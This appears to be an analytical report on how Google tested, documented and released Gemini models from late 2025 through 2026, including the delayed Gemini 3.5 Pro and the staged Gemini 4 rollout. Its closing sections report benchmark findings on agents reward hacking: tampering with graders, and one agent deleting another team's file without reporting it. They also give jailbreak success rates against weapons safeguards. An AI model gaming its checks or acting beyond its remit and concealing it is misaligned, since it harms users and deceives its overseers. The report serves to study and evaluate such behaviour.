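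Google's reassurance about weapons depends on the model lacking practical laboratory know-how, and Zvi's strongest point is that there seemed to be no good plan for noticing when that changes. Zvi's guess that the unpublished manipulation figures "must be pretty bad" is weaker, since Google withholds good results too. Zvi agreed with Google about AI research, saw no severe-risk problem with the model and did not call the release a mistake. Zvi was harsher about everyday use, complaining that Gemini 3 Pro made things up and told users what they wanted to hear.

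The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on text and vision among the models tested, but the center's figures put it only ninth on an index of risky behaviour. Zvi quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, making the same criticism, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

A reader who commented on Zvi's review gave Google credit for publishing its safety results with the model this time, a clear improvement since March.

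| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First public access | 25 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Products on the first day | AI Studio; the Gemini app for subscribers | Gemini app, AI Mode, AI Studio, Vertex AI, Antigravity |
| First model card | 22 days later | Same day |
| Results on severe risks | 34 days later | Same day |
| Names of outside testers | 157 days later | Same day, in the launch post |
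| Dates of the tests | Not published | Not published |

Google also no longer delayed a model card because of a release's label. It published one for Gemini 3 Pro even though the model was only a preview, which is close to what the British parliamentarians had asked for in August. They had also asked for the dates of outside tests, which Google still did not give.

### Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro

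In December 2025 Google brought the smaller Gemini 3 Flash to Search worldwide, and PPC Land reported that it was answering most users there. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses Gemini 3 Pro's results for severe risks because Flash was less capable, an approach the company had also taken with the 2.5 models. The company tested Flash separately against its content rules and found that it performed similarly to or better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

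Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) presents the model as the next step in the Gemini 3 series. The card doesn't give the day of publication, so it doesn't show whether Google again published the card on the first day of access.

According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the model ranked first of 147 on a combined benchmark index at release and later fell to 55th of 240. Google replaced it after 16 weeks, so developers who studied the November safety report before building on it had even less time to use it.

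## Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that missed its June 2026 date

Gemini 3.1 Pro was about three months old and still Google's flagship when the company held its I/O conference on 19 May 2026. Google released a smaller model that day, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and promised a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and never released the model to the public.

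### A small model for a billion people

Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, has only two sentences on 3.5 Pro, which say that Google's staff were already using the model and that the company looked forward to "rolling it out next month". The rest is about Flash, which Google made generally available that day without a preview stage. Everyone could use Flash in the Gemini app and AI Mode, developers in Antigravity, AI Studio and Android Studio, and businesses in Gemini Enterprise and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

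Gemini 3.5 Flash also became the default in AI Mode worldwide. AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, so this was a far larger day-one launch in Search than Gemini 3 Pro's, which was limited to American subscribers. Google had tied the Flash launch to the date of a conference. If a shared launch date shortened anyone's testing in 2026, it more likely affected 3.5 Flash than 3.5 Pro.

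The public record of that testing is Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). It is dated only "May", so it came out at most 12 days after the launch. In automated tests, the model broke Google's content rules for text 3.9 percentage points less often than Gemini 3 Flash, and 2.6 points less often across several languages, with no change on images. Specialists outside the development team attacked it by hand and found nothing egregious. The card has no test dates and no separate results for AI Mode.

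To assess 3.5 Flash for severe risks, Google relied mainly on its tests of 3.1 Pro. Its usual argument, that Flash is less capable than Pro, was weaker this time because 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and office work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% and 3.1 Pro scored 70.3%. Google DeepMind argued instead that Flash had no material new abilities in the areas covered by the company's safety framework. It also ran extra tests on cyber attacks, the risk closest to coding, and found the model still below the critical level. A new Pro model would probably have needed a full assessment. Without one, 3.1 Pro, which dates from February, remained the reference for smaller models.

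### The dates that passed

| Date in 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Smaller models released |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Promised for June | 3.5 Flash |
| Late June | Google changes the training data | |
| Mid-July | Second target date missed | |
| 16 July | Google says it is testing the model with partners | |
| 21 July | Promised "as soon as it's ready" | 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 13 August | | 3.7 Flash |
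| 2 September | Still "coming soon" on Google's website | 3.8 Flash |

The mid-July target comes from Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The article counts three missed deadlines but identifies only two.

Of the July models, 3.6 Flash went to developers, businesses and the Gemini app, while Search began to receive the cheaper 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. Google reserved 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version trained to find and fix security flaws in software, for governments and trusted partners. Google also said in the post that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4.

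The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" 3.5 Pro (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*). Google did not confirm this, and a spokesperson told Fortune for an article published three days later that the model was in testing. But by November the list of announcements on Google DeepMind's Gemini page went directly from 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4.

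### What ten employees told Bloomberg

Most public information about the cause of the delay comes from a 16 July Bloomberg article by Julia Love and Davey Alba, who drew on ten current and former employees. The blogger M.G. Siegler quotes it at length in *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans*.

Bloomberg described the model as "months behind schedule", although Google's public date had passed only 16 days earlier. If Bloomberg is right, the model was already late by Google's internal plan when Pichai promised it for June.

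The central problem was coding. In late June, Google changed Gemini's training data to improve its programming, but the results disappointed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* attributes that detail to one of the ten people. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, took it to mean that development had been reset between I/O and the missed launch. A full restart is unlikely, because Google had the results within about three weeks and the first long training run of a large model usually takes longer. The new data more likely went into later training.

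Bloomberg's sources also blamed the way Google prepares models for release. Several layers of stakeholders have to fit each model into a huge range of products, including Search, Maps and YouTube. One former employee said getting every department to move in the same direction was like boiling an ocean.

This explanation bears most directly on a shared model line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six product teams each have an independent 10% chance of needing more time before a release. If Google waits for all of them, the chance of a delay is 47% (1 − 0.9^6), compared with 10% for a model that serves one product.

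This explanation is less convincing for this particular delay. In the passages Siegler quotes, the employees say that the layers "can cause delays", which is a general complaint about Google. The same layers presumably existed for 3.5 Flash, yet that model reached the app, AI Mode and the developer tools in a single day. Search was not waiting for Pro either. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had never said 3.5 Pro would replace Flash in AI Mode.

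### One model family, several coding tools

Google had merged its model teams by 2024, but not the teams that build coding tools on top of the models. Cloud, DeepMind and the Android group each had their own, and some consumer teams were also involved. Li links DeepMind's team to AI Studio, Cloud's to Vertex and Android's to Android Studio. Two former employees told Bloomberg that Sergey Brin and others had pushed for faster work on coding but that competing factions had slowed them down.

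Four weeks before I/O, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) had already reported anxiety among Google's leaders about its coding tools and a plan to unite some of them. By July Google was consolidating these tools under Antigravity, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*.

Duplicated tools could weaken the model. In May, Pichai had said Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming job over many steps, and had linked this to Google's lack of a developer product like those that supply its competitors with data. Developers who use a popular coding tool show its maker, thousands of times a day, which suggestions they keep and which they reject. Fewer developers used Google's tools, and they were spread across several of them.

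Google's own engineers might have made up some of the difference, but the company had at first restricted them from using Gemini to write or analyse code because it feared that proprietary code would leak into training data. 杨 writes in *谷歌大跌5%*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, that Google later relaxed the rule but had by then lost a good deal of internal experimentation. Former employees also described colleagues who believed that people should write all important code. That resistance cannot have been universal, since Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code and engineers approved it.

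### A flagship that had to beat Flash

*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a different account from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash.

This explains why only the large model got stuck, which the talk of bureaucracy does not. Flash takes less computing power to modify, so several research teams can try different ideas on it at once, while each change to a Pro model uses more of a limited supply of chips. Flash therefore improved quickly, which raised the standard Pro had to meet. On DeepSWE, a test in which a model must make a working change to an existing program, 3.5 Flash solved 37% of tasks and 3.6 Flash 49%. By September, 3.8 Flash was at about 74% on version 1.1 of the test. The versions may not be strictly comparable, but a Pro candidate that looked good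 in May could easily have looked pointless by August.

The likely price of 3.5 Pro raised the bar further. Google charged $9 per million output tokens for 3.5 Flash and $12 for 3.1 Pro, and Willison presumed in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that 3.5 Pro would cost even more. Few customers would pay that for a model that was only slightly better at programming.

Kan and colleagues also blame the shortage of chips, which they attribute to Google Cloud selling and renting Google's own AI chips to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors. They estimate that more than 20% of the chips Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Those shipments start too late to explain the missed June date, though Google was already renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands of chips. Their openly polemical article put the odds of Google training a leading model again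 at "basically zero", but Google's own benchmark table for Gemini 4 Carbon, released that autumn, shows the model level with or ahead of its rivals on many tests.

### Search first, coding later

Two other news organisations did their own interviews. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while competitors worked on coding and agents. An employee who had worked on model training gave Axios a similar account for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*.

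If they are right, the shared model did play a part, though much earlier than any launch review. A company with a single flagship has to decide what that model should be good at. Google's largest businesses wanted a model that answered questions well, and cloud customers who wanted one that wrote code well had to use the same model. With a separate line for code, as Codey partly was in the PaLM 2 period, a coding team could have gone ahead on its own, but it would also have needed its own chips.

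Axios gave more weight to morale. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees described burnout. Some blamed it on being behind, and others on Google's April deal with the Pentagon, which allows the American military to use Gemini on classified networks. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time. In one week in June, Google also lost Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

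Google disputed that poor morale was holding back its models or that the Pentagon deal was driving people out in large numbers. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted. Those figures are relevant, but an average rate counts the loss of a Gemini co-lead the same as the loss of a new graduate. The timing is a better reason to doubt that low morale caused the delay. Employees date the coding problem to 2025 and the prominent departures came in June 2026, so the departures could have lengthened the delay but did not cause it. Low morale may be partly a result of the delay.

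The three sets of interviews may not be independent confirmations, because all the employees who discussed the delay spoke anonymously and some may have talked to more than one reporter. On coding, however, there is also a public statement from Pichai. Sophia and Cai's *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* reports that on the 22 July earnings call he named "coding and agentic coding" as an area where Google needed to improve. He otherwise defended Google's position, pointing to the gains of 3.6 Flash and insisting that Google was still at the frontier in many respects.

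On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab, and that Jeff Dean, Google's long-serving chief scientist, was leaving.

### Talks with the government

On 16 July, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash and other models with partners, and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government".

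The American government had interfered with other companies' releases that summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the week before, after government requests over national security delayed it. Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models for all users after an export control order of 12 June, and the government lifted the curbs late that month, once Anthropic had added safeguards. Google's flagship, due in June, would have launched during this period.

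Still, no published account mentions officials asking Google to hold the model back. Business Report describes the talks as covering AI model testing and wider safety standards. Google would have had good reason to disclose such a request, since it would have been a more flattering explanation for the delay than weak coding. The Journal also reported that Google discarded candidate models, which it would not have needed to do if it were only waiting for permission.

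### Extra weeks and extra testing

Google held Gemini 3.5 Pro back even though Pichai had announced its date on a conference stage and investors were watching. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% on the day Bloomberg reported the delay. Google had also held back Gemini 1.0 in late 2023. The 3.5 Pro delay is evidence against a simple version of the argument about shared schedules, in which Google releases a model on its announced date whatever its condition.

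Google could absorb the delay partly because it offers Gemini in several sizes. Search, the app and the cloud business all had a new Flash model. If Google had tied a major product to 3.5 Pro, as it tied AI Mode to Flash, missing June would have done much more harm.

The delay is much weaker as evidence about safety. Every reported obstacle concerned the model's capability, above all at programming. Customers and benchmark firms would have noticed mediocre programming within hours, so Google had a commercial interest in waiting. A safety fault may stay hidden for months, in which case the commercial interest favours release. Google's delay of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 is better evidence about safety.

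The delay did not necessarily give testers more time with any one version. Whatever Google's staff learned from using 3.5 Pro in May applied to a checkpoint trained before the data changed in late June, and test results for each discarded candidate would have applied only to that candidate. Google did not name the partners who tried the model in July or publish their findings.

Meanwhile, the gap between releases of the smaller Flash models shrank from 63 days to 23 and then to 20. Google did strengthen some protections, and it described 3.6 Flash as substantially harder to talk out of its safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse. For 3.8 Flash, Google said that AI agents had sped up development by repeatedly evaluating and refining the models, according to Shao. On the July earnings call, Pichai told an analyst that the plan for Gemini 4 was to release models "almost at a monthly cadence".

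## Gemini 4, released in stages in autumn 2026

Google first gave selected outsiders access to Gemini 4 on 30 September 2026, with a model called Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was Google's first new flagship since February, because Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had never come out. *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (Li, 2026) describes a new naming scheme and a model built for long, many-step work in coding, office tasks and cyber defence. Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, and three more Gemini 4 models followed in November.

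### The defenders' version and the public version

The first users were cyber defenders whom Google had vetted for its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they got Argon without its cyber guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse requests that could help an attacker. Defenders have good reason to want the guardrails off, because a request to find a way into a program looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

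Developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google told Axios that it would widen access after additional testing (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would come first, but Google gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Leaving the date open was sensible, because a bad test result in early October would then have caused Google little embarrassment. For 3.5 Pro, by contrast, Pichai had promised a June release at a conference.

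Thirteen days is little time to act on a bad result, though. Testers would have had to repeat much of their work after any new round of post-training. Google had held back Gemini 1.0 Ultra for about nine weeks and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for 73 days. An interval as short as Argon's suits narrower jobs, such as adjusting the filters around the model or watching how a small group of skilled users works with it.

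The interval also gave defenders a head start on attackers, but it was even shorter compared with the time defenders needed. The maker of the hospital software would have to write and test a patch, and then every hospital would have to install it. Google itself had asked for 90 days to deal with the calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini.

Defenders using a model without guardrails can help show how much damage it could do, which Google needs to know for its cyber threshold. But because they never encountered the public version's guardrails, Google needed other testers to find out whether those guardrails hold and whether they get in the way of ordinary programming.

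That version reached the Gemini app, AI Mode and developers on 13 October. The launch post, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), offered it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, and its page title described the model as "available for everyone". If Google ran a stage for paying customers only, it lasted less than two weeks.

### How long Google can have tested Argon

Google describes the testing mainly in a safety report of more than 90 pages. Google safety leads Dragan and Popa also published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), two hours after the launch post.

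Argon's card is dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that shows when the company published or last updated each card. The cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated to their release days, so Google must have published each by the end of that day, as it has regularly done since Gemini 3. Argon's date could be that of an update, so the index doesn't show whether the card first appeared on 30 September or only when the public got the model.

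None of these documents states how long the tests took, but Google said on 21 July, in a post about its new Flash models, that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4. If that run produced Argon, Google had 71 days to finish pre-training, do the post-training and test finished checkpoints before the defenders got the model, or 84 days before the public did. The testing must have taken less time than that, since pre-training alone usually takes weeks. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of Gemini products, told Axios that staff had tested Argon "in recent weeks", which is consistent with this. Some tests may have started earlier on unfinished checkpoints, as the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro did.

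Argon also needed some longer tests than its predecessors. Li reported that it can write up to a million tokens in one output, about 16 times the previous limit of 64,000. A fault that appears only after 200,000 tokens could not have shown up in a single answer from an older Gemini model, and looking for it takes far more computing time than testing a one-page answer. Google had warned a year earlier that Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour might get worse over a long conversation.

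### Sceptics inside Google

On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found the model's performance lacking in internal testing. Google told Bloomberg the account was inaccurate. Doshi told Axios that many employees were relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

Both accounts may be true of different people, since Google has tens of thousands of engineers and "some" and "many" could each describe a few hundred. Google also said Argon led on certain coding and office-work benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several. Mills cautioned that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. Employees' experience using the model on their own code is a useful check on that, but they are comparing it with whichever rival they liked before.

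The dispute is about Argon's quality, not its safety. It matters to testing only because Google had held back 3.5 Pro over the summer for weakness at programming. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Google tolerated in September a kind of criticism that had stopped it in July, perhaps because it could hardly go into a second winter with a flagship from February. Google's denial and the benchmark results count against that reading, and in the part Axios relayed, Bloomberg's sources did not say how widely their colleagues shared their view.

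Mills noted that customers might be more forgiving of Google's slowness in 2026 than in earlier years. OpenAI had just scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model over security problems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

### The government's early look

Google also put Argon through the US government's voluntary pre-release process, according to Mills. The process lets officials examine a model before the public can use it, and has no publicly known waiting period.

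The process may be based on the framework for evaluating frontier AI that the White House announced in August 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that officials decided not to publish that framework. If Google's model was evaluated under it, outsiders cannot know which abilities officials tested, what result would have worried them, or whether they had the version without safeguards or the public one.

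Secrecy has a real justification, since publishing a list of cyber tests would help a developer train its model to look harmless, and publishing a list of failures would help attackers. But secrecy also makes the phrase "pre-release process" nearly useless as public evidence, because outsiders couldn't tell a two-day examination from a two-month one.

Google was also under pressure to volunteer, because it had watched the government disrupt releases by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

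### What the law asks for on release day

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily passes the revenue test. It is less clear whether a particular Gemini model passes the computing test, because Google does not usually publish the figure.

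Such a company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The company may leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Google published the results on severe risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days late, which it could not lawfully do under this rule with a model above the threshold.

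SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it does not specify which tests to run or for how long. Google's Frontier Safety Framework promises a full assessment before a new frontier model is first made available outside the company, so California can hold Google to that promise for models the law covers. In effect, Google sets its own legal minimum, and it can change that minimum if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

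The staged release makes it unclear when Gemini 4 was deployed under this law. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Fairwind defenders were looking for flaws in real software, which seems closer to use than evaluation. If so, Google had to publish a report on 30 September, and the date in its index does not settle whether it did. Google could argue that the defenders were trusted testers. No court or regulator has said which reading is right for programmes of this kind.

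The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any "systemic" risks they find. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which Google signed in 2025, explains how companies can comply. Before putting a model on the European market, signatories assess four kinds of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They normally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators and send a safety and security report to the EU's AI Office. Google probably wrote its *Safety & Security Report* on Argon with the code in mind, since its title matches the name of the required report and its chapters closely match the four risks.

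So the EU code sets a minimum for testing, at least for the kinds of tests, while California mainly sets a minimum for disclosure, through a document the public can read. The code also expects companies to give evaluators adequate time, but a company that finishes quickly can argue that the time was adequate. The EU's AI Office sees more than California's regulator does, but most of what signatories send it is not published. They have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

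The possible fines also differ. Under the AI Act they can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, would be more than $10 billion. A fine that large could change a launch date, but delaying a flagship model for more than a few hours would cost more than a $1 million fine.

Both sets of rules allow one model's safety assessment to rely on another's. The EU code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least about as safe as one the company has already fully assessed, which suits the way Google handles its Flash models.

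### Three more models in nine days

| Release | Date in 2026 | Who got it | Public safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails | 30 September | Vetted cyber defenders | Uncertain on that day |
| Gemini 4 Argon, public version | 13 October | Gemini app, AI Mode, developers, businesses | Model card and safety post the same day |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Developers, by December at the latest | Date not established |
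| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | Developers, by December at the latest | Date not established |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Not established | Date not established |

The November dates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an American security company's public record of safety tests, and appear to be release dates. Google's developer price list included Carbon and Hydrogen by December. The newest entry in Google DeepMind's index of model cards is from 5 November, before any of the three came out, so the index cannot show whether they were released with model cards.

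Carbon came out exactly four weeks after Argon's public release, in line with the almost monthly pace that Pichai had promised investors in July. Hydrogen followed two days after Carbon, and Neon six days after that. Product teams would have to test them side by side or assume that a result for one is informative about the others.

Google's own documents encourage that trust. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a model released in August, refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. This avoids repetition when two models are nearly the same, but readers can't easily tell when they no longer are.

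### How often Gemini models cheat

On 1 December Gray Swan opened its tracker with results on 17 benchmarks. One of them, which measures reward hacking, is a good test of how similar Gemini models are. In reward hacking, an AI agent takes a shortcut to a good score without doing the job properly. The agent may tamper with the software that grades it, reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected.

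*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments. It ran each variant of a scenario five times, for at least 125 runs per model. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

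| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September, had the highest cheating rate of all 20 models, nearly eight times that of Neon, a Gemini 4 model released 11 weeks later. Another Gemini 4 model had a rate of 19.5%, the highest in that generation.

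The margins of error are wide because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its range as 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, chance cannot explain the 55-point gap between Neon and 3.8 Flash. In the worst case, a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, so its five repeats add no information. The standard error would then be about 5 points for Neon, 10 for 3.8 Flash and 11 for the difference between them. On the same assumption, the 11-point gap between Neon and Hydrogen could well be due to chance.

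Nobody outside Google knows why 3.8 Flash does so badly. One possible cause is Google's use of AI agents to evaluate and refine it, though this is a guess. Training hard against automatic scores tends to reward shortcuts, and a model can continue to take them in actual use. Google may have used similar methods for Gemini 4.

Whatever the cause, the result undercuts part of the case for applying one Gemini model's test results to another. Doing so can work for knowledge of weapons, but cheating is a tendency that depends heavily on a model's later training. A customer who tested Neon and found it fairly honest would learn almost nothing about how honest 3.8 Flash is, though Google offers both under the Gemini name.

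Customers do not always choose which model they get. If a developer had built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and did nothing, the agent moved to 3.8 Flash, the model that cheated most, on the day Gray Swan launched the tracker. This may hardly matter for a program that only summarises text, but an agent with permission to delete files is much closer to what Gray Swan tested.

A model's score on one hazard is a poor guide to its score on another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in the tracker on indirect prompt injection, which is some sign that Google's years of adversarial training have worked. They did less well on weapons. Gray Swan's attackers broke Neon's chemical-weapons safeguards in 5.7% of single attempts and its biological-weapons safeguards in 6.2%, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried the chemical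 safeguards ten times would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Neon and 13% against Astra. Faisal reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so persistent attackers may do better.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in how its rankings look. It says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and publishes the data for every model and environment. It tests the models as agents on set tasks, not in AI Mode, Gmail or the Gemini app, where Google's instructions and filters could make the same model behave better or worse.
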